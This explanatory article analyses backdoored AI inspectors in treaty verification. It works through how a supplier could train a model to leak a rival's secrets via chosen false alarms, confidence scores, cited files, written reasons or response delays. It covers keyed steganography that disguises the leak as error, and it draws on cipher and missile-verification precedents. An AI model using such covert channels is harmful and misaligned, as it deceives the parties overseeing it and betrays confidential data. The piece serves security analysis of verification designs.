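# Backdoored AI inspectors that leak a rival's secrets

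## Shared AI inspectors and who supplies them

An AI inspector is an AI model that reads the confidential records of one party (the inspected party) and reports to another (the inspecting party) whether the first is keeping an agreed rule. Much of the technical literature calls these parties the "prover" and the "verifier". The report, or verdict, is a word or two, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". Rival states or rival AI developers could use such a model to check on each other without opening their files to anyone on the other side.

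The arrangement works only if the model is trustworthy, which is hard to check. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers everything the model will do. The supplier, meaning whoever trained, fine-tuned or delivered the inspector, could have hidden a backdoor in it: behaviour that stays dormant until some feature of the input, the trigger, activates it. A backdoored inspector might give verdicts that look routine but also encode information from the records. Little published work addresses this threat directly, so most of the evidence has to come from related subjects: backdoors in AI models generally, covert channels (ways of sending information through something not meant to carry it) and the history of arms control.

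The case for an inspector starts with a conflict between verification and secrecy. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of AI agreements between states can depend on whether the parties can verify them. But the proof of compliance is in training code, data lists and logs, which laboratories guard most closely. Commercial oversight has the same problem. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, developers will not give outside evaluators deep access to their models because it could expose trade secrets, and credible oversight has stalled as a result.

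Human inspectors do not solve this, because they remember what they see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues for sending in code instead. The parties can write the code so that it keeps and transmits nothing beyond the agreed result, and both can inspect every byte of it. Inspection is much less useful when the code is an AI model, because two rivals can each have all the weights and still not know how the model will respond to an input neither has tried.

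Ordinary code, though, cannot answer most of the questions a treaty would raise, because they concern what documents mean. Cryptographic methods can run a language model on private data without revealing the data, but they are still too slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites one system that takes about five minutes to generate each word fragment with a seven-billion-parameter model. This is why there is interest in running a model unencrypted inside a sealed machine.

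### One inspection, from question to verdict

Suppose two rival states agree that no laboratory on either side will train a model on its own chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Supervisors read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and a laboratory that rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable may teach it to hide its real reasoning. Such a rule is plausible. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts monitorable chains of thought first in a list of rules that the United States and China might agree on. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026), a post describing a prototype inspector, gives "are you training on the model's chain-of-thought?" as a sample question.

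One laboratory is now due for inspection. Its training code and run logs would settle the matter. They would also show the rival state how large the next model is, what data went into it and which tricks made the training cheaper. An inspection that combines the published designs would go roughly like this:

1. The two sides settle the exact question, say "Did any training run between January and June reward or penalise the content of a chain of thought?", and the permitted answers. In *Auditor-in-a-Box* they write these into a Plan, together with every step of the computation, and both sign it.
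2. They agree on a model, and its supplier delivers the weights.
3. A sealed machine loads the model. Before any record goes in, both sides check remotely that the machine is running the agreed program and the agreed weights.
4. The laboratory encrypts its records so that only that machine can open them, and sends them in. In the design of Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, it also commits at the outset to a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every file, so that it cannot swap one for another once the questions begin.
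5. The inspector searches the files, opens those that look relevant and reaches a conclusion.
6. A small fixed program compares the inspector's answer with the list of permitted answers and blocks anything else. The verdict goes out, and the machine erases its memory.

A laboratory that thinks the verdict is wrong can appeal. *Auditor-in-a-Box* allows it to submit either a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that set off the alarm, or a second agreed question whose answer would clear it. Both kinds of evidence stay inside the machine. A dishonest laboratory could also leave the incriminating run out of the files. Because the inspector sees only the files it is given, the post proposes that human evaluators with wider access return periodically to look for activity outside the inspected records.

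### Three designs

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind set out the general form of this idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025). In what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment, two parties who lack a trusted go-between use a capable model instead, after fixing the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model must be trustworthy and good enough for the task, it must keep no memory between uses, and the routes by which information enters and leaves must be explicit and frozen. One of their examples resembles a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' private data unsafely, and the business wants to protect its secrets. The model reads the code and the database and may answer only "YES" or "NO". The paper is a proposal, and Shumailov and colleagues concede that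 its privacy rests on heuristic assumptions about the model, whereas cryptography would offer a proof.

*Auditor-in-a-Box* turned much of this into software. Its prototype runs an open-source language model on real secure hardware. In its worked example, a user uploads a batch of her own chat messages, and an AI company can ask only what share of the conversations concerned work. The company receives only aggregate counts. The post acknowledges that the work is at an early stage. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see each side's data, and no counterparty with a real motive to break the guarantees has tried yet.

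Rowstron's is the most thoroughly tested of the three. An "auditor" model sits between the data owner and the questioner, and may answer only True, False, Unsure or Error, with no explanation. The data owner caps the number of questions (40 in the paper's standard setting), which limits how much a hostile questioner can learn by asking about a secret piece by piece. A second model, on the questioner's side, breaks a broad question into narrow ones that fit the four answers.

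Rowstron tried this on 21 published computer science papers and their code, treating the code as private. When the inspecting side held the right paper, the system usually confirmed that the code implemented it, and the exceptions seemed correct when a person checked them. When the inspecting side held a paper chosen at random from the other 20, the system answered "no" every time. Answers to questions of judgement, such as whether the code seemed complete or its cryptography was sound, should not have depended on which paper the inspecting side held, but Rowstron counted 18 that changed between the two rounds. An inspector that asks whether a reward function "penalises the content" of a chain of thought will also meet borderline cases, where accidental inconsistency is hard to distinguish from deliberate manipulation.

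Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to rivals. Rowstron emulated the secure hardware, and the model that did the reading, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers, outside the enclave. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and expects it to disappear as providers start offering frontier models inside secure hardware.

### What the sealed machine proves

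The sealed machine in all three designs is a trusted execution environment, or enclave: a hardware-isolated area of a processor that keeps data private and proves which code ran. The privacy comes from encrypting and isolating memory, so that even the owner of the computer cannot read what is inside. The proof comes from a procedure called remote attestation. The processor computes a hash of the code it has loaded and signs that hash with a secret key held in the hardware, together with a nonce, a fresh random number that the checking party has just chosen. The nonce stops anyone from replaying an old signature. Duddu and He, who built a version of the 2025 proposal, extend the procedure to the model itself:

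signature = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

If one digit of one weight changes, the hash changes and the check fails. Hashing the weights took about a minute for each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and it was needed only once per start-up.

Companies already use enclaves for sensitive work. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a test of a Gemini model on confidential questions in an enclave, where Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights. Harack thinks enclaves are probably good enough for commercial secrets but doubts they would hold if the United States or China tried hard to break in. Cankaya designs a system in which the two sides never have to trust the same chip.

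Even if the hardware is perfect, the laboratory in the example knows only that a file with a certain hash ran on its records and that nothing except the verdict left the machine. It does not know whether the verdict is honest. A backdoored model has a hash like any other, so the enclave will correctly certify that it ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the related point that, for ordinary software, attestation ties a run to one specific piece of code and helps only a party that knows what that code is. A patient reader can largely work out what a program of a few thousand lines does by reading it, but cannot do the same for a model.

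*Auditor-in-a-Box* treats ensuring that the agreed model is running as a software engineering and security problem, which attestation handles. It calls ensuring that the model does what the parties expect "an alignment-style problem", and the design simply assumes that the model will classify faithfully on the kind of data it was built for.

The other designs depend on the same trust. Shumailov and colleagues consider that an adversary might compromise the model, but they assume that somebody has already vetted it and found it "free of known vulnerabilities and backdoors". Such vetting can only rule out flaws that the vetters are able to find. The researchers' most extreme thought experiment has the same gap. In it, the model is built directly into a chip, which the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints, then operate inside a cage that blocks radio signals. The X-ray would show that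 the chip matches the blueprints, but it would not expose a backdoor that the supplier had included in them.

Rowstron describes the auditor as the only component that both sides trust, and publishes its source code to make that trust possible. The attacks in the paper come from a questioner who asks too much or an inspected party that plants instructions in its files. Duddu and He's threat model covers curious participants and malicious ones who send hostile queries, but not a malicious supplier of the model. These limits are reasonable for a first design, but all four works assume that the inspector has no backdoor, which is what rivals most need proved.

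### Who might supply the model

The inspecting party has the clearest motive to plant a leak. It wants the secrets, receives the verdicts, and would know how to decode them. For the hardest case, Cankaya assumes that the verifier is a government working with all its domestic companies to take the other side's weights, code and training data. In the chain-of-thought example, a government that supplied the inspector could train it to alter a few verdicts depending on, say, whether the laboratory's next model is finished.

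An inspected party that supplied the inspector would instead want a clean verdict whatever the records contain. It controls the files, so it can place the trigger itself, perhaps as an odd comment in a configuration file. Rowstron's prototype already lets the inspected party choose the outside model that the auditor consults and provide the access key. This is sensible because the party can rely on its existing confidentiality contract with the provider, but it also gives the party some influence over the inspector.

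Inspection agreements between rival states usually bind both sides, so the same model may read one state's records one month and the other's the next. A state that built the shared inspector could want it both to pass its own laboratories and to leak secrets from its rival's.

A third party, such as a company in a neutral country or an international institute, might sell secrets or come under government pressure, even if it has no declared interest in either side's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors of AI companies be subject to mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These measures would also make sense for a supplier of AI inspectors, but they might not be enough, because a backdoor leaves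 only normal-looking verdicts, without the kind of report that lets others dispute a biased human audit. A third party that planted a leak would need to see the verdicts, either because the two sides publish them or through an accomplice on the inspecting side.

The remaining candidate is a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Shumailov and colleagues use Google's Gemma as their example, and note that using enclaves favours open models, because full attestation is impractical when the weights are secret. Both sides can then study the same file for as long as they like, but Shumailov and colleagues and *Auditor-in-a-Box* both warn that a party with its own copy can rehearse an attack offline until it works.

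An open-weight model still has a supplier. Gemma comes from an American company, and if Cankaya's premise about governments and their companies is right, then for a Chinese laboratory, Gemma comes from the inspecting side. The agreed model may also need further training before it is fit for the job, and whoever does that training becomes a supplier too. Duddu and He trained small add-on sets of weights to stop three open models from repeating private text, and an inspector would probably need similar training before it could read training logs well.

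Cankaya's paper treats software as untrusted, even after inspection, unless it is formally verifiable or made at home by the party relying on it. Nobody can formally verify a large language model in that sense, and one model cannot be home-made for two rivals at once, so no shared inspector would meet this standard for both.

### Why a neutral supplier may not appear

The obvious remedy is a supplier that both sides accept as neutral. Arms control agreements give a rough idea of how often rivals have accepted something similar. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements between 1959 and 2015. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 had the parties inspect each other. In multilateral agreements, 53% of the mechanisms had the parties inspect each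 other, 26% relied on a body that the treaty created and 21% on an existing outside body.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws on the same database and gives an example of the bilateral pattern. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

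The Uppsala figures are an imperfect guide to AI inspectors, because they record who did the inspecting, not who built the instruments, and because human inspectors are not software. But the nearest equivalent of one party inspecting another is a state that brings its own model, so the supplier with the strongest motive to leak controls the weights. The stakes are also higher than they were at Votkinsk, because an inspector model reads the training logs, while an American inspector at the gate saw trucks.

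A larger treaty might do better. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say multilateral treaties tend to use a neutral secretariat because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and a secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They recommend creating an international inspectorate specifically for AI. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight and build the international body over the longer term, so the first agreements would not have one.

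Even that body would have to build or obtain a model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million, and that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. An inspectorate that paid weapons inspectors' salaries would struggle to train a competitive AI inspector and keep replacing it. It would more likely adapt a model from one of the leading developers, most of which are based in the countries it was set up to inspect.

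## How a routine verdict can carry a secret

Suppose the inspecting state supplied the inspector and secretly wants to know whether the laboratory has started using a particular training technique, X. The agreed question is whether the laboratory has trained on chains of thought, which has nothing to do with X. So the state trained the model to answer honestly when the code shows no sign of X and to report a violation when it does. The laboratory does use X, so the model returns a verdict of "not compliant". The laboratory appeals, proves that it never trained on a chain of thought, and wins. The official record shows one corrected mistake, but the state has learned that the laboratory uses X. A verdict of "compliant" would have revealed that the laboratory does not.

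A reader proposed this example in the first comment on the post that introduced the prototype with an appeals process. X is both the secret and the trigger. The appeal helps the rival, which would otherwise have to wonder whether the alarm was a signal or a real violation. The laboratory can hardly avoid appealing, because if it doesn't, it accepts blame for a breach it did not commit.

### Why an output filter cannot stop it

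The filter at the end of the inspection stops a model from printing a password or a page of code, but it lets the signal about X through because "not compliant" is a permitted answer. The filter could catch the false alarm only by determining the correct verdict itself, and if a simple program could do that, the two sides would not need a model.

Repeating the computation does not help either. In Cankaya's design, computers trusted by different parties each evaluate the evidence, and no result is released until their outputs match. This protects against a tampered chip, but computers running the same backdoored weights will all raise the same false alarm. Cankaya lists detecting backdoors in inspectors as an open research question.

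This problem is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program does not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson observed that such a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly produces wrong results. Some leaks are crude, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later. The program can also encode information in the amount charged on the customer's bill. No access rule can block this leak, because the owner has to receive a copy of the bill. Restricting the bill's form can reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

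Lampson called outputs like the bill legitimate channels. A verdict is one too, since an inspection is pointless unless the inspecting party receives the result. (Gustavus Simmons later found a channel of this kind in a scheme for monitoring missiles.)

Lampson had a complete remedy, called masking, in which the customer, not the program, determines what goes into the channel. This can work for a bill if the vendor publishes its prices and the customer calculates the charge, because the program then can't affect the amount. It does not work for an inspection, because a verdict that the laboratory determined would be worthless to the rival. Lampson also mentioned a less demanding alternative for a customer who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit how much the channel can carry. For verdicts, that limit is easy to calculate.

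### How many bits fit into the verdicts

A bit is the answer to one yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an inspector gives N verdicts and chooses each from k permitted answers, it can produce k^N different sequences, so the sequence can carry at most

N log₂ k bits.

A series of 500 verdicts of "compliant" or "not compliant" can carry at most 500 bits. Rowstron uses the same formula to limit how much hostile questioners can learn. In a session of 40 questions with four possible answers each, they can get at most 80 bits. The formula depends only on the machine's output, so it applies equally to a dishonest model.

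To leak as much as possible, the inspector would have to report violations about half the time, whatever the records contained, and the laboratory would soon notice and refuse to use it. A supplier who wants the leak to last has to keep false alarms about as rare as an honest inspector's, so the inspector can leak much less.

The lower limit comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies a compromised server that smuggles a model's weights out inside its ordinary chat replies. It starts from the general result that a hidden message can contain no more information than the entropy of the output that carries it. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) explains it as average surprise, in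 which an outcome with probability P has a surprise of −log₂ P bits, so a certain outcome has none and a rare one has a lot.

Suppose false alarms occur at rate f and the backdoor controls where they fall. The average surprise per verdict is the binary entropy

h(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f),

and N verdicts can carry at most N h(f) bits. If one verdict in a hundred is a false alarm, each false alarm has a surprise of 6.64 bits and each clean verdict only 0.0145. Weighted by how often they occur, these average 0.081 bits per verdict, or about 40 bits over 500 verdicts.

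Five false alarms among 500 verdicts can carry 40 bits if the supplier makes good use of their positions. In the simplest code, the supplier reserves ten verdicts for ten secret yes-or-no questions, with an alarm meaning yes. If half the answers are yes, five false alarms convey only ten bits. The supplier can send more by dividing the 500 verdicts into five blocks of 100 and raising one false alarm in each. An alarm at position 37 in its block means the number 37, so the five alarms spell out a ten-digit number, which is about 33 bits. If the alarms can fall anywhere, there are about 255 billion ways to place them, which is nearly 38 bits. Letting the number of alarms vary as well brings the total close to the limit.

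The result depends heavily on how many false alarms the parties tolerate:

| False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms in 500 verdicts | Most the verdicts can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 6 bits |
| 1% | 5 | 40 bits |
| 5% | 25 | 143 bits |
| 10% | 50 | 234 bits |
| 50% | 250 | 500 bits |

If innocent parties can easily clear themselves on appeal, designers may be tempted to accept a higher false-alarm rate in exchange for a more sensitive inspector. Going from 1% to 5% would more than triple the information a backdoor could send.

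These figures are upper limits because they assume conditions that favour the supplier. They assume that the laboratory is compliant throughout, so every alarm is false, and that the receiver knows this or learns it from the appeals. They also assume that the backdoor controls all the false alarms, whereas a real model would make some unintended errors that garble the message.

The machine also erases its memory after each inspection, so the model cannot keep track of how much of the message it has sent, or collect a secret from one set of files and release it gradually later. The position code can still work if the same secret appears in the files every time, as the laboratory's main training code might. The model can reread the secret at each inspection, use a date or file number to work out which verdict it is giving, and raise the alarm only at the position that encodes the secret.

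### What forty bits can hold

Model weights are far too large to send through this channel. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a one-terabyte model, which is eight trillion bits. At 40 bits per 500 verdicts, sending it would take 200 billion rounds of 500 verdicts. The researchers count the size of the weights among the defender's main advantages, and note that a thief who needs months or years may end up with a model no longer worth having.

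A short secret gives the defender no such advantage. In 1994, Moskowitz and Kang of the US Naval Research Laboratory warned against judging a channel only by its capacity, the rate it can sustain over a long period. They described a channel that takes one unit of time to send its first bit, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. Its long-run capacity is zero, but it can still deliver a four-bit message perfectly in 15 units of time. They proposed a "small message criterion" that also accounts for how long the message is and how accurately it arrives. In the technique X example, one extra false alarm in 500 barely changes the inspector's average rate, but a receiver that knows in advance which verdict to watch gets a complete answer.

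Forty bits can encode 40 yes/no answers, an eleven-digit passcode, or several quantities. If the rival knows only that the laboratory's next model has between 100 billion and 100 trillion parameters, seven bits can narrow that range to one of 128 steps, each about 5.5% larger than the last. Another seven could give the amount of computing used in training to similar precision, and four could give the month of release. That leaves 22 bits for yes/no questions, such as whether the laboratory uses X.

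Lampson's billing program could have sent numbers too, but only if its author knew where in the data to find them. A language model can read a thousand pages of logs and reduce them to the one fact the supplier wants. The supplier's main constraint is that it must choose its questions before it delivers the weights, unless the wording of a later inspection question can select what the model looks for.

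A modern 256-bit cryptographic key does not fit into 40 bits, or into Rowstron's session limit of 80 bits, and Rowstron is right that reconstructing one from a single session is infeasible. But the limit applies to each session separately, so four sessions of 80 bits would be enough to leak the whole key if the laboratory had not changed it in the meantime. An inspector restricted to 1% false alarms would need about 3,200 yes/no verdicts.

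### Reasons, scores, citations and delays

This assumes that the inspector releases only a verdict. Inspecting parties will want more, because a verdict without reasons is hard to act on. Cankaya describes an inspector built by Hausenloy and Li that uses measurements from a computing cluster, such as power use and temperature, to judge whether the cluster is training a model or running one. The inspector returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals it relied on. Each addition to the verdict lets a backdoor leak more information, and in most cases the verdict can still be correct, so the laboratory has nothing to appeal.

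In *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) trained image classifiers to answer one question about a face while secretly answering another through their confidence scores. One classifier reported the probability that a person was smiling. Any value above 0.5 meant "smiling", so 0.95 and 0.75 gave the same official answer. During training, the researchers pushed the score towards 0 or 1 for one sex and towards the middle for the other. Anyone who knew this could then read the person's sex from how far the score was from 0.5.

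Rigging the classifier barely reduced its accuracy at detecting smiles, from 92.1% to 91.7%. The receiver could identify the person's sex from the rigged score alone 94.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% from an ordinary classifier's score. The attack works even when users can see every weight in the model and keep everything except the score private. Rigged classifiers tended to give less decisive scores, which might arouse suspicion, but Malekzadeh and colleagues found they could reduce this difference by weakening the hidden signal.

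These were small image classifiers with about 250,000 parameters, and the hidden attribute was easy to see in the picture. A language model that reads code is a very different system, but the same arithmetic applies. An inspector that reports "compliant" with a whole-number confidence from 50% to 99% can give that verdict in 50 ways. Its choice of confidence can carry up to 5.6 bits per verdict, or about 2,800 bits over 500 verdicts, without a false alarm.

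The inspector can also leak information through its choice of which file to cite. If it can point to any one of 1,000 equally plausible files, its choice can carry almost ten bits. Cankaya suggests that the machine could disclose the hashes of suspicious data when it finds a violation. This would help an honest investigation, but it would also let a backdoored inspector leak more with each false alarm by choosing which record to flag.

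Written reasons are the widest channel of all, because there are so many reasonable ways to phrase a sentence. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the best schemes for hiding messages in a language model's text can use nearly all of its entropy. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026), a maliciously fine-tuned model reads a secret in its prompt and hides it in a fluent reply. The attacker sorts all the word fragments that the model can write into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1, and the model picks each fragment from the group that matches the next bit of the secret. At one bit per fragment, a 100-fragment explanation could carry more than twice as much as 500 bare verdicts at a 1% false-alarm rate. (The researchers behind another attack of this type, TrojanStego, measured how reliably a model can be taught to do it.)

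Even a model that nobody has tampered with can reveal secrets in free text. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), language models were told a secret word and then wrote stories. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed not to reveal the word "cactus", set its story in sun-scorched country near Arizona and included a greenhouse full of succulents. A guesser found the word in the ninth round. When the same model was told to actively hide the word "patience", the guesser failed to find it in all 20 rounds. An honest inspector that explains its verdict might therefore reveal something about the files it has just read. A stronger instruction might help, but only if the model is trying to follow it.

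Moskowitz and Kang distinguish channels that send different responses from channels that send the same response at different times, and a backdoored inspector can use both. Rowstron's auditor may make up to 50 file requests per question, so a backdoored version could easily take longer over some questions than others. If the receiver can tell 16 different delays apart, each verdict carries four extra bits. Timing leaks are easier to fix than the others because software outside the model can control when the answer is sent. Rowstron suggests making every response take the same time, say 20 minutes, though the prototype does not do this.

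### How a key makes the pattern look like error

The position code has a weakness, because a laboratory that lists its false alarms would notice exactly one in every block of 100. Honest errors at a rate of 1% would produce that pattern in five blocks in a row less than 1% of the time. The laboratory also knows its own secrets, so it could check whether the positions encode any of them.

The supplier solves both problems with a secret key, a random number that it builds into the model and gives to the receiver. The model uses the key to scramble the message and to determine which verdicts stand for which part of it. The receiver uses the same key to reverse the process. The laboratory doesn't have the key, so it sees false alarms on unrelated dates, three in some months and eight in others, as it would with an inspector that makes mistakes.

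*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a method by Zamir (2024) that hides a message in a language model's replies without changing how often each reply occurs. Researchers have proved that nobody without the key can feasibly tell these replies from the model's ordinary ones. The proof does not transfer directly to an inspector. It concerns the random choices a model makes as it writes, and a one-word verdict involves very few of them. It also assumes an unaltered process whose output the altered one imitates, but a backdoored inspector's weights are altered and there may be no unaltered version to compare it with.

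That lack of a comparison helps the supplier. Nobody knows how many false alarms an honest inspector would raise on the laboratory's private files, so the parties have to estimate the rate by testing the model the supplier delivered. A dishonest supplier benefits if the model has a reputation for occasional mistakes. Its model could also occasionally exceed the normal rate. An inspector that averages five false alarms in 500 verdicts will produce ten or more about 3% of the time by chance, and ten deliberately placed alarms could carry around 70 bits.

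The key is vulnerable because the model needs it, or something equivalent, to encode the message. It therefore has to be somewhere in the weights, and the laboratory may have a copy of those. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* considers a defender who can inspect and query the model but has not been given the key. The paper's attack assigns word fragments to groups using random cuts through the space of numbers in which a model represents words. If the defender does not know the random seeds, reconstructing the groups and recovering the secret is much harder, though not impossible.

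### Whether a few bits matter

The reader who came up with technique X thought that the leak might be acceptable, since only a few bits would escape even in the worst case. Cankaya is much stricter, but only about leaks to the rival. On the laboratory's own servers, the concern is that the laboratory might run forbidden work and smuggle out the results. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such leaks below kilobits per second, which could be enough to make the forbidden work impractical. But the machine that evaluates the evidence contains devices that the rival controls, and it gives them access to weights, customer data and training data. Cankaya writes that "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential" there, and that there is "practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier".

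Cankaya does not explain which secrets would fit into so few bits. Weights, the first item on the list, are too large. The example of technique X supports the strict view better than anything in the working paper. A laboratory may have spent a year finding out that X works, and a rival that learns this from one verdict can stop exploring the alternatives.

Part of the disagreement is about the number of verdicts. One inspection with a yes/no answer can leak at most one bit. A weekly inspection can leak at most 52 bits a year, or about four at a 1% false-alarm rate, so "a few bits" is a fair description of the reader's case. Cankaya, however, expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads every day. If it released a separate verdict for each of a million workloads, even one false alarm in 100,000 would mean ten a day, and those ten could carry about 180 bits.

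The supplier chooses which bits leak, so a laboratory can't assume they will be as harmless as many of the small secrets it already loses through published papers and staff who change jobs. The supplier has no reason to use a false alarm to learn something it could read in a paper, and will ask about whatever it has failed to learn in other ways. A bit or two may well be tolerable when a regulator checks how a company handles personal data, if the regulator has little use for the company's secrets. Between rival states, Cankaya's caution seems the better starting point. Cankaya leaves open what leakage budget, "if any", would be acceptable when equipment fails and has to try again. To set that number, a laboratory would do better to start from the shortest facts it must keep secret, some of which are a single bit long, than from the size of its records.

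## Precedents in missile verification and cipher machines

In the late 1970s, Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, discovered that a plan for letting the Soviet Union count American missiles could also have leaked which silos held them. The missile field had 1,000 silos, so ten bits, which can take 1,024 values, were enough to identify a silo with a missile in it.

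*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan from 1978 that would have let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in the field without learning which silos held them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), explains how it would have worked. Giant trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, and observers could not tell whether a truck was carrying one. The Soviet Union would have had to hit every silo to be sure of destroying the missiles in a first strike. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there and send that single bit to Moscow through an American monitoring facility.

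If the reports had gone directly to Moscow, the Soviet Union could have seen which silo each one came from. But if an American operator handled them instead, the operator could change "full" to "empty" and hide missiles that exceeded the limit. So the reports needed signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge.

Simmons says the plan concerned the Minuteman missile, but one published account suggests Simmons may have confused it with the newer MX. The problem is the same for either missile. According to a State Department history, President Carter announced a system on September 7, 1979 for moving 200 MX missiles among shelters in the western states. The system involved 23 shelters, and if each missile had its own 23, five bits would be enough to locate it.

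### How a valid signature hides a number

A digital signature is a number the sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. The Soviet sensor would hold the secret key and the Americans the public one, so the Americans could open every report and confirm that it contained one bit before passing it on.

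This arrangement came from plans to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, in which the "host" was the country that housed the sensors. Older ciphers use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host that had the key in advance could have forged reports. The other side would therefore release the key only after the sensor had sent each report, and until then the host had to trust the sensor. Using separate keys to encrypt and decrypt seemed to remove the need for trust on both sides.

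Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the flaw with a one-bit example. Suppose the sensor has two secret keys, and a report encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text. The sensor uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the report and finds only the word "full." A receiver who knows both keys can recover the hidden bit by encrypting "full" with each key and checking which result matches the report. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

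If a sensor's report had 1,024 valid versions, the sensor's choice among them could encode a silo's number. The earliest subliminal channels held only a couple of bits, so a sensor would have had to spread the number over several reports. By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits.

The increase came from schemes that use a fresh random number for each signature. In one by Taher ElGamal, the signer of a message m picks a random number r, calculates a number x from it, and solves

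m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

for y. Here u is the secret key, p is a public prime number, and "mod p − 1" means that only the remainder after dividing by p − 1 counts. The signature is the pair x and y. Different values of r produce different pairs, and all of them pass the check. A dishonest signer uses the hidden message as r. The receiver, who knows u, recovers it by solving the same equation for r. The signed message is about three times as long as m: a third of it is the open message, a third protects against forgery, and the last third is free for the hidden message.

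A receiver who knows the secret key can also forge signatures. Simmons (1993), in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, showed that an American government scheme also allowed smaller channels that prevent this by letting the signer keep the key private. In a simple method that Anderson describes, the two accomplices agree on, say, ten positions in the signature, and the signer tries random numbers until the right ten bits appear there. That takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is little work for a computer.

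Where such a leak is unacceptable, Anderson recommends a scheme such as RSA, in which the signer chooses no random number and each message has only one signature. The missile plan never went into use. Anderson writes that a later missile treaty let the Soviet side name 20 silos, which the Americans would uncap for Soviet satellites to inspect. This openly reveals the contents of 20 silos, but it doesn't require a Soviet device in any of them.

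### A Swiss firm with secret owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines that governments used to encrypt messages to their embassies, spies and armed forces. Miller (2020) reported in the *Washington Post* article *The intelligence coup of the century* that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly owned the company and weakened its machines. Miller drew on a 96-page internal CIA history from 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. Both come from the agencies that ran the operation and probably present it too favorably, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic.

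Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed in 1951 to sell the best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company released an electronic model, the H-460, whose inner workings the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy the company for about $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein helped them hide the purchase. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, while the CIA continued until 2018. More than 120 countries used the machines. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines.

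A cipher machine of this kind mixes a message with a long stream of characters that should look random. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a circuit could produce a stream that looked random and endless but repeated soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The rigged machines did not transmit their keys, and the NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could break them much more easily, in some cases in seconds instead of months.

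Crypto AG made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. Remote attestation would prevent a supplier from secretly swapping in a different version of an AI inspector, but a supplier that can plant a trigger doesn't need two versions, because the same model can inspect its supplier's records properly and leak secrets from the rival's.

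According to the German history, the flaws had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if anyone found them, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". In 1982 Argentina became convinced that its machines had exposed its messages to Britain during the Falklands War. The company sent its scientific adviser, Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician whom the two agencies had recruited. Widman suggested that the NSA had cracked an outdated speech scrambler and said that Argentina's main machine was still unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from the company. The supplier of an AI inspector could use the same excuse for false alarms.

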